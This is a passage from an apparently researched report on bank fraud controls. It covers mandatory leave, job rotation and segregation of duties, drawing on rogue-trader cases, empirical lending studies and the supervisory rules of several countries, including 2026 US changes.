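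In October 2025 the Federal Reserve removed references to reputational risk from the guidance. It kept the two-week minimum and the conditions on clearing, remote access, instructions, substitute staff and waivers.

Leave can weaken segregation of duties if the bank arranges cover carelessly. When an employee who normally approves wire transfers enters them for an absent colleague, the bank has to suspend her approval rights or block her from approving her own entries.

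### Rules and recommendations

SR 96-37 is supervisory guidance, and neither it nor the FDIC's current text is a regulation. Under the FDIC text, examiners determine whether a bank requires all officers and employees, not only those in sensitive posts, to be absent for at least two consecutive weeks. Examiners don't have to carry out every procedure at every bank.

A bank may still find it hard to ignore its supervisor's recommendation. The DFPI's 1985 letter acknowledged that no California statute or regulation explicitly required two weeks of vacation. But examiners listed breaches of the policy as violations in their reports, and the letter warned that a violation could lead to regulatory action.

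In 2015 the Reserve Bank of India advised banks to adopt mandatory leave and to identify some highly sensitive posts whose holders would have to take it without warning. Its *Mandatory Leave for Employees Posted in Sensitive Positions or Areas of Operation* (2021) made all mandatory leave unannounced and required banks to send employees in sensitive positions away for at least ten working days in a single spell every year.

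The Reserve Bank of India (2025) has since put these requirements into binding directions for commercial banks. Each bank's board must approve a policy for listing the sensitive positions. Auditors must report breaches even when the bank seems to have a justification, and must examine the transactions of staff who did not take the required leave.

Employees on mandatory leave in India lose access to everything connected with their work except internal email. This leaves a gap, because they can email instructions to a colleague, and the leave provisions do not expressly prohibit the colleague from following them.

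Banks can also make mandatory leave less of a surprise by counting other absences towards it. Maharashtra Gramin Bank, an Indian rural bank, has its managers keep a confidential schedule of proposed leave. But its policy also counts sick leave, training and postings outside the bank, provided the bank deactivates the employee's logins. An employee who knows the date of a training course can prepare for the absence.

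*MaRisk* (2026), a circular on risk management from Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, requires banks to transfer responsibility for a trader's positions to another employee for at least ten consecutive trading days a year. During this absence, the trader must have no access to the positions. In June 2026, BaFin softened the obligation by making it depend on the nature, scale and complexity of the bank's trading.

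The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Guidelines on Risk Management Practices* (2006) recommended an absence of five business days for risk managers and control staff as well as those who take risks. Supervisors on leave were not to give their staff operational instructions. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2012) added guidance to its rulebook that banks "should" have a two-week leave policy.

| Supervisor | Minimum unbroken absence | Staff covered | Status |
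|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Two weeks, or longer if pending items need it | Sensitive positions | Guidance |
| FDIC | Two weeks | All officers and employees | Procedure for examiners |
| Reserve Bank of India | Ten working days a year, unannounced | Sensitive positions | Binding rule |
| BaFin | Ten trading days a year | Traders | Obligation, scaled to the bank's trading |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore (2006 text) | Five business days a year | Risk-taking, risk management and control staff | Guideline |
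| Central Bank of Bahrain | Two weeks | Officers and employees | Recommendation |

### How long the absence has to be

A simple model shows when leave will expose a fraud. Suppose an employee must act every u working days to keep the fraud hidden, and takes L days of leave. If the employee misses a step, the discrepancy comes to light once the pending items clear, which takes c days.

An employee who knows the dates of her leave can do the upkeep just before she goes, or ask for dates that begin just after it. The next step then falls due u days into the absence, and someone sees the discrepancy c days after that. Announced leave exposes the fraud only if

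u + c ≤ L

If the leave comes as a surprise, it can begin at any point between two rounds of upkeep. The next step is equally likely to fall due at any time from 0 to u days later. The chance that the discrepancy comes to light during the absence is therefore

(L − c) / u

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

If a fraud needs attention every 15 working days and its items clear in four, ten days of announced leave will miss it every year, because 15 + 4 is more than ten. Surprise leave of the same length has a (10 − 4) / 15, or 40%, chance of exposing it. If each year's leave starts at an independent, random point, the fraud has about a 22% chance of going undetected through three years of leave. This is a good argument for India's rule, although unannounced absences are harder to staff.

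The model also shows that meeting the Federal Reserve's condition that pending transactions must clear does not guarantee detection. Transactions in this example clear in four days, so a ten-day absence easily meets the condition. But if the employee can plan for the absence, the fraud still goes undetected, because nothing goes wrong until the upkeep falls due.

These calculations hold only if the stand-in recognizes the discrepancy whenever she sees it. If she recognizes it only half the time, the 40% chance falls to 20%.

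### One fraud that two weeks exposes and one that it misses

The loan clerk's lapping scheme is easy to catch while she is on leave. Suppose the software marks a loan overdue if she doesn't cover a missing repayment within two days. The bank then sends a reminder, and the borrower telephones with proof of payment within another five days. If the clerk uses one borrower's repayment to cover another's loan on the evening before her leave, the first borrower's loan becomes overdue on day two. That borrower calls by day seven, and the stand-in who answers finds that the money went to the other borrower's loan.

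A one-week absence would be too short here, because the clerk would be back on day six, in time to take the call herself and apologize for the mistake.

Suppose a trader buys €50 million of shares without permission. To make the position look hedged, he records a false sale of the same shares to another bank, with settlement 60 working days later. The back office will not ask the other bank to confirm the sale until 15 days before settlement, and will get an answer within two days of asking. The trader therefore has 45 days before he must cancel the false sale and enter a new one.

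He enters a fresh false sale just before a two-week holiday. His stand-in sees a purchase and a matching sale, and nothing falls due while she is in charge. Announced leave would have to last 47 working days, more than nine weeks, to guarantee exposing the fraud. Surprise leave of ten days would have a (10 − 2) / 45, or about 18%, chance of exposing it.

The bank would do better to confirm every trade with the other party soon after the trader enters it. If the back office sought confirmation within two days, the trader would have to intervene within that time to hide each false entry, so a short absence would be enough to expose him. BaFin requires banks to confirm trades promptly and to monitor whether the other party's confirmation arrives. Without such a control, the stand-in has to rely on the trader's own records.

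A fraudster may also have to update several records at different intervals, and the shortest interval matters most. If the trader had bought futures instead of shares, the exchange would settle gains and losses in cash every day, while the false sale would produce no cash. A stand-in who compared the position with the cash might notice the difference within a week.

### Toshihide Iguchi at Daiwa

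Toshihide Iguchi traded US government bonds at the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank, and lost about $1.1 billion in unauthorized trades between 1984 and 1995. He also controlled the branch's custody records. He covered the losses by selling bonds that Bankers Trust, an American bank, held for Daiwa and its customers, then forged Bankers Trust's statements to hide the sales.

This fraud fits the supervisors' premise well. Customers expected interest on bonds that Iguchi had already sold, and sometimes asked to sell those bonds. To pay them, he had to sell more bonds and falsify more records. Customers could ask to sell at any time, so he could not do all of this in advance.

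It is less clear that a two-week absence would have exposed Iguchi. A stand-in who asked Bankers Trust for a statement would have seen that bonds were missing, but one who relied on the statements in Iguchi's files would have found out only when a payment failed. No stand-in caught him, and he confessed in a letter to Daiwa's president in July 1995. The investigations established how he hid the losses much more firmly than how much leave he took, so the case supports the premise that concealment needs upkeep but does not test whether mandatory leave would expose it.

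### What other rogue traders' absences show

Kerviel told French investigators that he had taken only four days off in 2007, and that this should have made his managers suspicious. The figure is his own, and he was trying to shift some of the blame to them. If it is right, Société Générale missed an obvious warning. But he favoured false trades that would not need confirmation for some time, so he might have been able to prepare for an announced holiday.

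Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell Lipton found in their inquiry that John Rusnak could trade from home and on holiday using software on a laptop. His time away from Allfirst's office therefore did not count as an absence in the Federal Reserve's sense. Cutting off his access would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because his false options lasted about a month. He could have replaced them all before leaving and returned before they expired. A stand-in would probably have had to telephone the banks in Asia to find the fraud.

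As Nick Leeson's losses grew, he had to act more often to hide them. In 1993 he mainly needed false entries at the end of each month, and could have taken two weeks off in between. By early 1995 he was requesting money from London so often that even a few days away would have risked exposing him. A bank that relies on mandatory leave may therefore catch a fraud only after it has become large. Leeson also ran the back office, and its settlement staff were used to following his instructions, so his stand-in would have had to work independently of them.

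At National Australia Bank, four traders on the same desk took part in the concealment, so if one went on leave, the others could maintain the false entries. A stand-in from the same desk provides no protection against this, and a bank that suspects collusion has to put the whole team on leave at the same time or bring in someone from outside.

The alleged fraud at Punjab National Bank is the clearest counterexample to the premise that an employee must be present to keep a fraud hidden. If the investigators' account is right, the fraud stayed hidden for about eight months after Gokulnath Shetty retired, because the old guarantees had not yet fallen due. Two weeks of leave would probably not have exposed it unless his stand-in had compared the bank's SWIFT messages with its ledger.

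### The missing evidence on effect

No published study appears to isolate the effect of block leave on bank fraud. Surveys of fraud investigators report smaller losses at organizations with such policies, but the surveys combine mandatory leave with job rotation.

The effect of mandatory leave on fraud would be difficult to measure. Banks that enforce leave probably also reconcile their accounts more carefully, so a simple comparison with other banks would attribute the effects of other controls to leave. A new leave policy could also make fraud appear to rise at first, because stand-ins would discover old schemes. Researchers also could not count the frauds that the policy deterred employees from starting.

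India's 2021 rule applied to all the banks it covered within the same six months, so researchers have few obvious banks to compare them with. Germany's 2026 change might be more useful if some banks shorten their absences and similar ones do not, but researchers would need many years of data because large frauds are rare.

A bank could check whether block leave helps it detect problems by recording how it discovered each internal fraud, whether the employee was away at the time, and what the stand-in noticed. It could also plant a harmless discrepancy in an absent employee's work and see whether the stand-in reports it. Neither method would measure how well block leave deters fraud.

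### Theft in a single act

Block leave offers little protection against employees who steal once and do not try to hide it. Suppose a wire operator and a checker send $5 million to an account abroad on a Friday afternoon and flee the country. The reconciler will find the missing money that evening without anyone taking leave, but too late to stop the payment.

A single theft can also remain hidden without upkeep. Someone who copies a confidential file leaves the original in place, so they have no balance to correct or customer to reassure. In the model, u is then longer than any possible absence, and leave has almost no chance of exposing the theft. A stand-in might find traces of preparation, such as an unexplained login or a new payment template, but only if the employee goes on leave before the theft.

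Cutting off access prevents the absent employee from stealing during those two weeks, but he can wait until he returns. A bank that fears a single irreversible act therefore has to rely on controls that operate before the act, such as a second person's approval.

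## Job rotation

Job rotation moves employees between posts or clients on a schedule. An employee covering two weeks of leave can set an unusual file aside until the absent colleague returns, but a successor has to take responsibility for it and has months to study it. Even a fictitious sale that falls due too late to be exposed during a trader's two-week holiday will come due under his successor if he changes desks.

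Rotation can also work before anyone moves, because an employee who expects a successor to read her files may disclose a problem herself. The best evidence for this comes from lending, where banks record both what a loan officer reported about a borrower and whether the borrower later repaid.

### Why an officer might report bad news first

A loan officer often recommends a loan to a firm and then reports on how likely the firm is to repay. If the firm gets into trouble, an honest report makes her recommendation look poor. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) sets out a simple model of how she chooses what to report.

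In the model, an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. A skilled officer's loan is sound with probability p, and an unskilled officer's with probability 1 − p. If the loan is bad, a skilled officer notices with probability q and an unskilled one with probability 1 − q. Both p and q are above one half. An officer who reports a bad loan therefore gives the bank reason to think that she chose badly, but also that she is observant. After her report, the bank puts the probability that she is skilled at

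(1 − p)q / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

Suppose p is 0.7 and q is 0.65. The formula gives 44%, lower than the 50% she started with. If no successor is coming, she does better to stay silent. A bank that expects officers to hide bad news learns nothing from her silence, so its estimate stays at 50%.

Now suppose a successor will take over, and the bank expects officers to report what they know. The successor had no part in the loan, so he gains by reporting any problem, and he has a 50% chance of noticing this one. If he reports it, the bank concludes that his predecessor chose badly and also failed to notice, and its estimate of her falls to 19%. If he finds nothing, the estimate rises to 59%. If she stays silent, the estimate now averages 39%, so she does better to report the loan herself, which gives her 44%.

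Rotation does not always lead her to report the problem. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, reporting gives her only 27% and silence gives her about 40%, so she hides the problem even though a successor is coming.

### A three-year rule in Argentina

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini tested the model on a large multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized firms in Argentina. The Journal of Finance published their study in 2010, with the same main findings as their 2008 working paper.

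The 2008 version covers 100 loan officers and 1,248 firms. The bank recommended that no officer keep a client for more than three years, but managers did not apply this policy strictly. After 34 months together, an officer and a firm had a 58% chance of parting within the next three months. The monthly chance of a change was below 5% for the first two and a half years and rose above 15% just before the three-year mark.

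Each month the officer rated the firm from 1 (safest) to 5. She could choose freely among 1, 2 and 3, while 4 and 5 were for firms already in default. A favourable rating might mean she was hiding bad news or the firm was doing well. To tell the difference, the researchers used Argentina's public credit registry, which showed how other banks rated the same firm in the same month. The median firm borrowed from seven banks. If the firm's business declined, all of them had reason to lower their ratings, but the three-year rule affected only this bank's officers.

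Firms that officers rated 2 at the end of the first year were 20 percentage points more likely to default within a year than firms rated 1, after controlling for other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year the difference had disappeared, so an officer's choice between 1 and 2 did not help predict default beyond what other banks' ratings already showed. At the end of the third year, when rotation was near, the difference was 28 percentage points.

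The ratings had also become too favourable during the first two years. In the third year officers lowered them by about 12% of a standard deviation on average, a modest change that mainly affected the firms more likely to default.

Officers who kept their clients after the third year had changed their ratings in the same way, so the prospect of rotation was enough to cause the change. The bank also had a computer rating based only on financial statements, repayment history and collateral. That rating's accuracy did not change as rotation approached, which suggests that officers were disclosing what they already knew rather than collecting more information.

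Hertzberg and colleagues measured the effect on careers by counting the firms that the bank later assigned to each officer. An officer who downgraded a firm late in the relationship went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. If her successor downgraded it within six months of the expected handover date, the first officer's estimated penalty was 2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the measure and the statistical controls. The successor suffered no clear penalty. Officers over 38, the oldest quarter, did not change their ratings as rotation approached, perhaps because the bank had already formed its opinion of them.

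The size of the penalty for officers who had not disclosed bad news is less certain than the change in ratings, because successors exposed few problems. Downgrades were ten times as common in the six months before the expected rotation as in the six months after it. The model predicts this, since officers should have disclosed most bad news before the rotation.

### Crop loans in India

Rotation made lending worse at an Indian bank partly owned by the government. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2021), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, examined nearly 44,000 crop loans that 14 rural branches made between 2005 and 2012. Each branch's manager was its only loan officer, and the bank normally moved managers after about three years. Every loan was due in a single payment after 12 months, so a manager who made a loan in her thirtieth month could expect it to fall due under her successor.

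Loans that officers made near the end of their expected tenure defaulted more often than their earlier loans:

| When the officer made the loan | Increase in the default rate |
|---|---|
| Last six months of expected tenure | 10 percentage points |
| Last three months | 18 percentage points |
| Last month | 22 percentage points |

The average default rate was 63%, counting any loan the farmer had not repaid in full by the due date. The bank classed 27% of the loans as non-performing, which generally required the farmer to be more than a year late.

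Bhowal and colleagues concluded that officers chose borrowers less carefully when they expected someone else to collect the loans. Their best evidence comes from officers whose moves were delayed and who therefore collected loans they had expected to hand over. These loans still had a default rate about 15 percentage points higher than the same officers' earlier loans. Because the same officer made and collected each loan, neither a successor's inexperience nor the loss of a personal relationship with the farmer can explain the difference.

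Successors may also have neglected the loans they inherited. Default was more common the longer a successor had managed a loan, although the researchers consider this evidence only suggestive. Farmers who had borrowed from one officer and repaid under the next also waited over a month longer for their next loan.

### Hard and soft information

The two banks' officers relied on different kinds of information. Hard information is anything another person can verify, such as a firm's accounts or repayment record. Soft information is what an officer learns from personal contact, such as whether a borrower is honest. The Indian farmers had no accounts, tax returns or public credit histories, so the officers had to rely mostly on soft information.

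Suppose two farmers have repaid every earlier loan. One has relatives who would help after a bad harvest, while the other plans to give up farming. A careful officer would find this out and lend only to the first. If a careless officer lends to both and the second farmer defaults a year later, her successor cannot prove that she never asked. She can say that the farmer's plans changed, or that the successor should have visited him. The bank cannot tell which of them to blame, so neither officer has much reason to make an effort.

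In Argentina, the firms had documents and paid interest during the loan. A successor therefore had more evidence to show his superiors when he reported a downgrade, and the bank could connect the downgrade to his predecessor's reports.

Bhowal and colleagues also found both effects within the Indian bank. This matters because comparing two banks in different countries is weak evidence by itself, as their loans differed in many other ways. The Indian officers' only hard information was whether a farmer had defaulted on an earlier loan. Near the end of their tenure, officers were less likely than earlier to lend to farmers who had defaulted. They apparently took more care over the default record, which a successor could check, and less over everything else.

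This distinction will still matter if software does more of the lending. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company whose loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when decisions involved more soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. If a model handles the hard information, the officer is left to judge the soft information, which is the part of the job a successor is least able to check.

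### What happens to borrowers when their officer leaves

Rotation also breaks up working relationships, even when both officers are diligent. Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, followed 187,000 very small businesses that borrowed from BancoEstado in Chile between 2006 and 2008. They compared what happened to clients whose loan officers fell ill, took maternity leave, resigned or were dismissed. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

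| Reason the officer left | Client gets a new loan that month | Up-to-date client misses a payment | Client over 60 days late defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 5.98% | 4.04% | 33.26% |
| Sickness | −1.19 | +0.95 | No clear change |
| Maternity leave | −1.03 | +0.76 | +8.54 |
| Dismissal | −1.77 | +0.92 | +12.28 |
| Resignation | Little change | +1.16 | No clear change |

Resignations did the least damage. Officers who resigned usually gave a few weeks' notice, so they had time to brief their replacements, and Drexler and Schoar argue that they also had a reason to, because they wanted to protect their reputations in a small industry. This result is tentative because only 15 officers resigned. Defaults were already rising in the month before officers were dismissed, so the figures for dismissals partly reflect earlier bad lending.

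Clients of sick officers were more likely to borrow from another bank, which suggests that many of these clients were still good risks. BancoEstado lost business because the replacements did not know the clients as well. Di Maggio and Van Alstyne's *Information Sharing, Social Norms and Performance* (2013) studied rotation itself at another commercial bank and also found that it destroyed soft information about local borrowers.

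A scheduled rotation allows time for a proper handover, so it should disrupt work less than a sudden illness. But a handover also lets a dishonest employee explain away suspicious files. The bank can reduce this risk by having someone other than that employee choose a few files for the successor to verify directly with the customer.

### Staff turnover in Brazil

Frequent staff changes may also affect a bank's overall results. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2022), in *Labor Turnover and Bank Risk*, matched employment records with the monthly accounts of Brazilian banks in each municipality from 2003 to 2019. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in turnover was associated with loan growth 30% above average, short-term return on assets 20% below average and reserves for bad loans 9% below average. The effects on loan growth and profitability were smaller when employees moved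 within the same bank, the closest equivalent to rotation. Turnover among loan officers did more harm than turnover among other financial staff.

Turnover could be a result of a bank's lending rather than a cause, since a bank that plans to lend more will hire more people. The researchers therefore predicted each bank's turnover from turnover at other local employers. That helps, but a local boom could raise both turnover and lending even after their adjustments for income and retail sales. The falling profits are better evidence of harm than the low reserves, because a bank with safer loans also needs to set less aside.

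A later version, *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk* (Norden, Van Doornik and Wang, 2025), reached the same general conclusion and found stronger effects when turnover reduced experience. *Skilled Banker Mobility and Bank Default* (Heo and Ongena, 2025) also found that the movement of skilled bankers can make banks more fragile. Both results are more worrying for a bank that loses staff to competitors than for one that moves them to another branch, because their old colleagues can still consult them after an internal move.

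### Fixed or unpredictable dates

Employees can plan around a fixed rotation date, as they can with block leave. The Argentine officers kept quiet until the third year, and the Indian officers relaxed near the end. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest random rotation, because the threat improved reporting even among officers who stayed. The Indian evidence also somewhat supports unpredictable dates. Among loans that passed to a successor, those from officers who left early defaulted less often than those from officers who served their full term.

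However, random moves might be too weak a threat. If a bank moved each client to a new officer once every three years on average, the chance of a given client being moved in any month would be about 3%. The Argentine officers faced similar odds for much of the first two and a half years, and their ratings still deteriorated. A bank could raise the odds by moving officers more often, but would then lose more of what they know about their clients. Instead, it could keep clients with their current officers and have a second officer review a random selection of files.

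### How far the lending studies apply to fraud

These studies measured how accurately officers reported and how well their loans performed, not how many frauds occurred, so they provide only indirect evidence about theft. Hertzberg and colleagues argue that their results do not fit collusion between officers and borrowers. If the bank had suspected collusion, it should have considered officers who reported bad news in the middle of a relationship with a borrower especially trustworthy, but their careers suffered. Officers who withheld bad news were probably trying to avoid embarrassment rather than conceal a crime.

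An embezzler has much less reason to report herself than the Argentine officer had to disclose a failing loan. The officer lost some of her clients, while an embezzler who confesses loses her job and may go to prison. If she knows a successor is coming, she could instead repay the money quietly, resign, or insist that nobody else can do her work. Rotation might still deter her from stealing, and if it doesn't, her successor might find evidence of the theft.

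A successor is more likely to detect a fraud that left hard information. One telephone call can disprove a false option like John Rusnak's, but a weak loan approved for a bribe looks much like an honest mistake. Drexler and Schoar faced this difficulty in Chile, where repayments might have worsened because the departing officers had been lending to friends. They thought this unlikely, partly because new lending to borrowers already in default fell only after dismissals, but they could not rule it out.

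Wire operators and reconcilers work almost entirely with hard information and have few clients to lose. Rotation should therefore do less harm in these posts than in lending, and a successor should find it easier to prove that something is wrong. These studies concentrated on lending and did not test either prediction. Banks should be wary of rotating such staff to a trading desk, since Jérôme Kerviel and Kweku Adoboli both came from trade support.

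## How bank supervisors made these controls a requirement

Banks separated duties to protect their own money long before anyone required it. Supervisors require it to protect depositors, the deposit insurer and other banks as well, since a bank's owners can lose no more than they invested and these others may bear the rest of a large loss. The resulting requirements range from non-binding international texts to rules that a regulator can fine a bank for breaking.

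### The Basel Committee's lessons from the 1990s

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a forum where supervisors and central banks from the main financial centres agree common standards, but it has no power over any bank. In September 1998 it sent supervisors around the world its *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations*, which it still lists as current.

The committee had studied banks that lost large sums through weak controls, and it found five recurring faults, all of which were present at Barings. Senior managers supervised badly and did not make staff take controls seriously. Banks misjudged the risks of new activities. Basic controls such as segregation, approval and reconciliation were absent or did not work. News of problems did not reach senior managers. Auditors missed problems, or managers did not fix the ones auditors found.

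The sixth of the framework's 13 principles is that banks should have "appropriate segregation of duties" and should not give staff conflicting responsibilities. The committee's example is one person who runs both the front and back offices of a trading operation, as Nick Leeson did. It also mentions conflicts outside trading, such as one person both approving and making a payment. The committee says banks should periodically review the duties of key employees to make sure none of them could conceal wrongdoing.

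In 2003 the Basel Committee introduced separate principles for operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. It revised them in 2011, and its *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021) updated them again, mainly on technology and the management of change. The principles warn that conflicting duties may allow people to hide losses unless the bank has dual controls or other countermeasures. Dual control therefore serves partly as a substitute for separating duties. This is safe only if the second person comes from outside the team with the conflict, since two colleagues who work on the same ledger could steal together.

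The committee's Core Principles set standards for supervisors themselves. Better Regulation's *Principle 26* (2024) gives the version in force since April 2024, under which the supervisor determines that banks have adequate internal controls. These include having different people commit the bank to a transaction, pay out its money and account for the result. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess countries against the Core Principles, so a supervisor that neglects them may receive a critical report.

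### Two sets of American guidelines

In 1991, after a wave of bank failures, Congress told the federal banking agencies to set standards for internal controls, which they did in 1995. The OCC's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Standards for Safety and Soundness* (2023) call for every insured bank to have controls suited to its size and risks, with clear lines of authority and "adequate procedures to safeguard and manage assets". They do not mention segregation of duties or dual control; examiners get those details from their manuals, which describe how a safe wire room or vault works.

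Although they are called guidelines, supervisors can enforce them. If a bank fails to meet a standard, its supervisor may demand a plan for meeting it. If the bank does not submit an acceptable plan, or does not carry it out, the supervisor must order the bank to correct the failure.

The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards* are more explicit, listing "dual control procedures, segregation of duties, and employee background checks" for staff who have access to customer information. A bank must consider whether each measure suits it, but has to adopt only those it finds appropriate. An examiner would therefore find it easier to fault a bank that never considered dual control than one that considered it and gave a plausible reason for doing without.

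These guidelines, the American text that names both controls, protect only personal information about individual customers, so they do not apply to a manufacturer's $5 million wire. They mainly address employees who might disclose or misuse records. The text that covers the bank's money leaves the controls to examiners.

### Germany and the European Union

German supervisors issued minimum requirements for trading in October 1995, eight months after Barings collapsed. These later became part of MaRisk, BaFin's circular on risk management. MaRisk requires banks to separate trading from settlement and risk control up to and including the management board, so the board member responsible for trading may not also be responsible for the people who check the trades.

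This matters when traders and settlement staff disagree. At Allfirst, such disputes went to a treasurer who was also responsible for trading profits. Under the German arrangement, the head of settlement can take the dispute to a board member who is not responsible for them. The chief executive may still favour the traders, but only by overruling another board member.

MaRisk applies the same idea to lending. Loans that carry significant risk need a vote in favour from both the department that deals with the borrower and a department that does not. MaRisk loosens this requirement for smaller banks and minor business.

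The Committee of European Banking Supervisors, a forerunner of the European Banking Authority (EBA), published guidelines on operational risk in market activities in October 2010. Many of them address weaknesses that Jérôme Kerviel had exploited at Société Générale. Under the guidelines, banks should control the nominal size of positions as well as the net risk, reconcile margin payments with the positions in their books, and make sure that staff carry out confirmations.

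Under the EBA's 2021 guidelines on internal governance, banks should assign conflicting activities to different people. To count as independent, a control function must be organizationally separate from the work it checks, and its staff may not perform that work. Its head may not report to a manager of the activities under review, and its staff's pay may not depend on how well those activities perform.

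### British rules and named managers

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority labels each provision of its handbook as a rule or as guidance. The rule on segregation requires only that a firm's senior personnel "define arrangements concerning the segregation of duties". Under the more detailed guidance, nobody should normally have unrestricted authority to initiate a transaction, bind the firm, make payments and account for them.

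Read literally, the guidance would allow one person to do any three of the four tasks. Someone who can initiate a transaction, commit the firm and make the payment could still steal, although a separate accountant might notice. A firm does not break the law merely by departing from guidance, but the regulator can use the guidance when judging whether the firm's controls were adequate.

Since March 2016, British banks have also had to give each senior manager a written statement of responsibilities. If a bank breaks a requirement, the regulator can discipline the manager responsible for that area, but it must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A written statement would have settled which Barings manager had to supervise Leeson's daily trading, but it could not have ensured that the manager supervised him well.

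Regulators have rarely held individuals personally accountable. In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined the former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee a supplier before a failed computer migration in 2018. The case did not concern segregation of duties, but a manager responsible for payments could similarly be asked whether they had checked that the segregation worked.

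| Text | What it asks for | Legal force | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel framework and operational risk principles | Segregation, with dual control as a countermeasure | None directly | Banks, through their national supervisors |
| US safety-and-soundness guidelines | Suitable internal controls | Failure can lead to a plan, then an order | Insured banks |
| US information security guidelines | Consider dual control and segregation | Duty to consider, then adopt what is appropriate | Banks holding personal customer information |
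| MaRisk | Separation up to the management board | Circular interpreting Germany's Banking Act, which BaFin can enforce | Banks that BaFin supervises |
| European guidelines of 2010 | Confirmation, margin checks and limits on nominal size | Guidelines for national supervisors to apply | Banks with trading activities |
| EBA governance guidelines | Different people for conflicting activities | Supervisors and banks must make every effort to comply | EU banks and their supervisors |
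| UK handbook | Defined arrangements for segregation | Binding rule with non-binding guidance | Banks and many investment firms |

### How supervisors test compliance

A bank's internal auditors are the first to test these controls. They can extract everyone's permissions, look for forbidden combinations, and ask an employee to try approving his own payment in a copy of the system. The American safety-and-soundness guidelines require internal audit to be independent and to verify what managers have done about material weaknesses. Barings lacked that follow-up after its auditors recommended that Leeson stop running the back office.

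Examiners then review the auditors' work and recommend improvements, according to the Federal Reserve's *Internal Audit Function and Its Outsourcing*. This saves them from repeating every test, but they may inherit the auditors' mistakes. For instance, an examiner who relied on the Allfirst auditors' test of a single currency option would have learned no more than the auditors did.

American examiners rate banks under CAMELS, a system named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component and the bank as a whole from 1 (best) to 5. Failure to separate duties mainly affects the management score. A poor score can restrict the activities of the bank's parent company and slow its applications to expand, so a bank has reason to avoid one even without the threat of a fine.

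Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a demand for correction sent to the bank's directors, for a specific weakness. If this fails or the weakness is serious, the supervisor can issue a cease-and-desist order, which it can enforce in court and which may be followed by fines.

In May 2024, Britain's PRA and Financial Conduct Authority fined Citigroup's London trading subsidiary a total of about £62 million after a trader's mistake revealed a missing safeguard. In 2022 the trader had meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked part of the order, but about $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader cancelled the rest. The trader could dismiss the warnings alone, and the firm had no absolute limit that would have rejected the whole order. The regulators focused on the missing limit, but requiring a second person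 to approve any override would also have prevented the trader from dismissing the warnings alone.

### What changed in the United States in 2025 and 2026

A rule that took effect on 2 November 2026 made it harder for American supervisors to act on weak controls that have not yet caused a loss. In it, the OCC (2026) and the FDIC defined an "unsafe or unsound practice", the usual legal ground for an order against a bank. The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already caused material harm or be likely to cause material harm to the bank's finances or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

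An MRA requires a lower probability of harm. Examiners can issue one if they could reasonably expect material harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. They can also issue one for an actual violation of banking law, but the two agencies do not count a departure from guidelines as a violation. If a weakness falls below the threshold for an MRA, examiners can make only a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore.

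Suppose a bank with $60 million of capital lets one operator both enter and release wires of up to $20 million. Nobody has stolen anything, and the chance of a theft is 1 in 200 each year, or about 5% over ten years. A $20 million theft would cost the bank a third of its capital, but few people would call a 5% chance "likely", so the practice might not justify an order. An examiner could still argue for a matter requiring attention (MRA), because the agencies explain that a foreseeable outcome need not be the most probable one.

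If the bank had $60 billion of capital, the same theft would cost it 0.03% of its capital, which is hard to describe as material harm. The agencies say they will apply a lower threshold of materiality to riskier and more complex banks and look at individual business lines, but they don't intend to count harm to a narrow product that is immaterial to the whole bank. One operator's excessive permissions at a large bank would therefore probably result in an observation.

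Critics of the proposal raised this difficulty in general terms. Some wrote that a "likely" standard would stop supervisors from addressing rare but very costly events, or would let them act only when it was too late. Others argued that poor policies and procedures are early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that the critics had not demonstrated such a link and that the claim did not match their own supervisory experience, but they gave no figures either.

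The trading cases support the critics up to a point. At the end of 1992 Leeson's hidden loss was still small relative to Barings' capital, but his control of both the trading and back offices was obvious. An examiner who waited for material harm would have acted too late. However, these cases all ended badly, and nobody knows how many banks had similar weaknesses and came to no harm. The agencies also reasonably argue that directors who receive forty minor findings may overlook the one that could make the bank fail. They cite Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 because of its finances rather than a dishonest employee.

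The rule leaves supervisors several other ways to act. Examiners can use the facts behind an observation to support a bank's rating. Agencies can still require a compliance plan under the safety-and-soundness guidelines, although those that want fewer findings about process may seldom do so. The new definition also does not apply to individuals. The agencies dropped the proposal to include them because an employee of a huge bank could behave very badly without materially harming it, then move to a smaller bank and do the same there.

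Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) describes another change, this one in the OCC's manuals. Examiners must now close an MRA once the bank has made the correction and someone has validated it, without waiting to see whether it lasts. That suits a one-off repair such as removing a permission, but it is riskier for a control that people have to perform every day. National Australia Bank's back office, for example, stopped checking internal trades, and UBS had a confirmation rule that was not operating. A repeat finding can bring tougher action, but only after an examiner or auditor has looked again.

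The Federal Reserve did not join the rule. According to Crowell, it adopted a similar approach through guidance in April 2026, reserving formal findings for deficiencies with a significant probability of significant harm. State supervisors have not changed their approach. A New York examiner could therefore make a formal finding about a shared password that a federal examiner would record as an observation.

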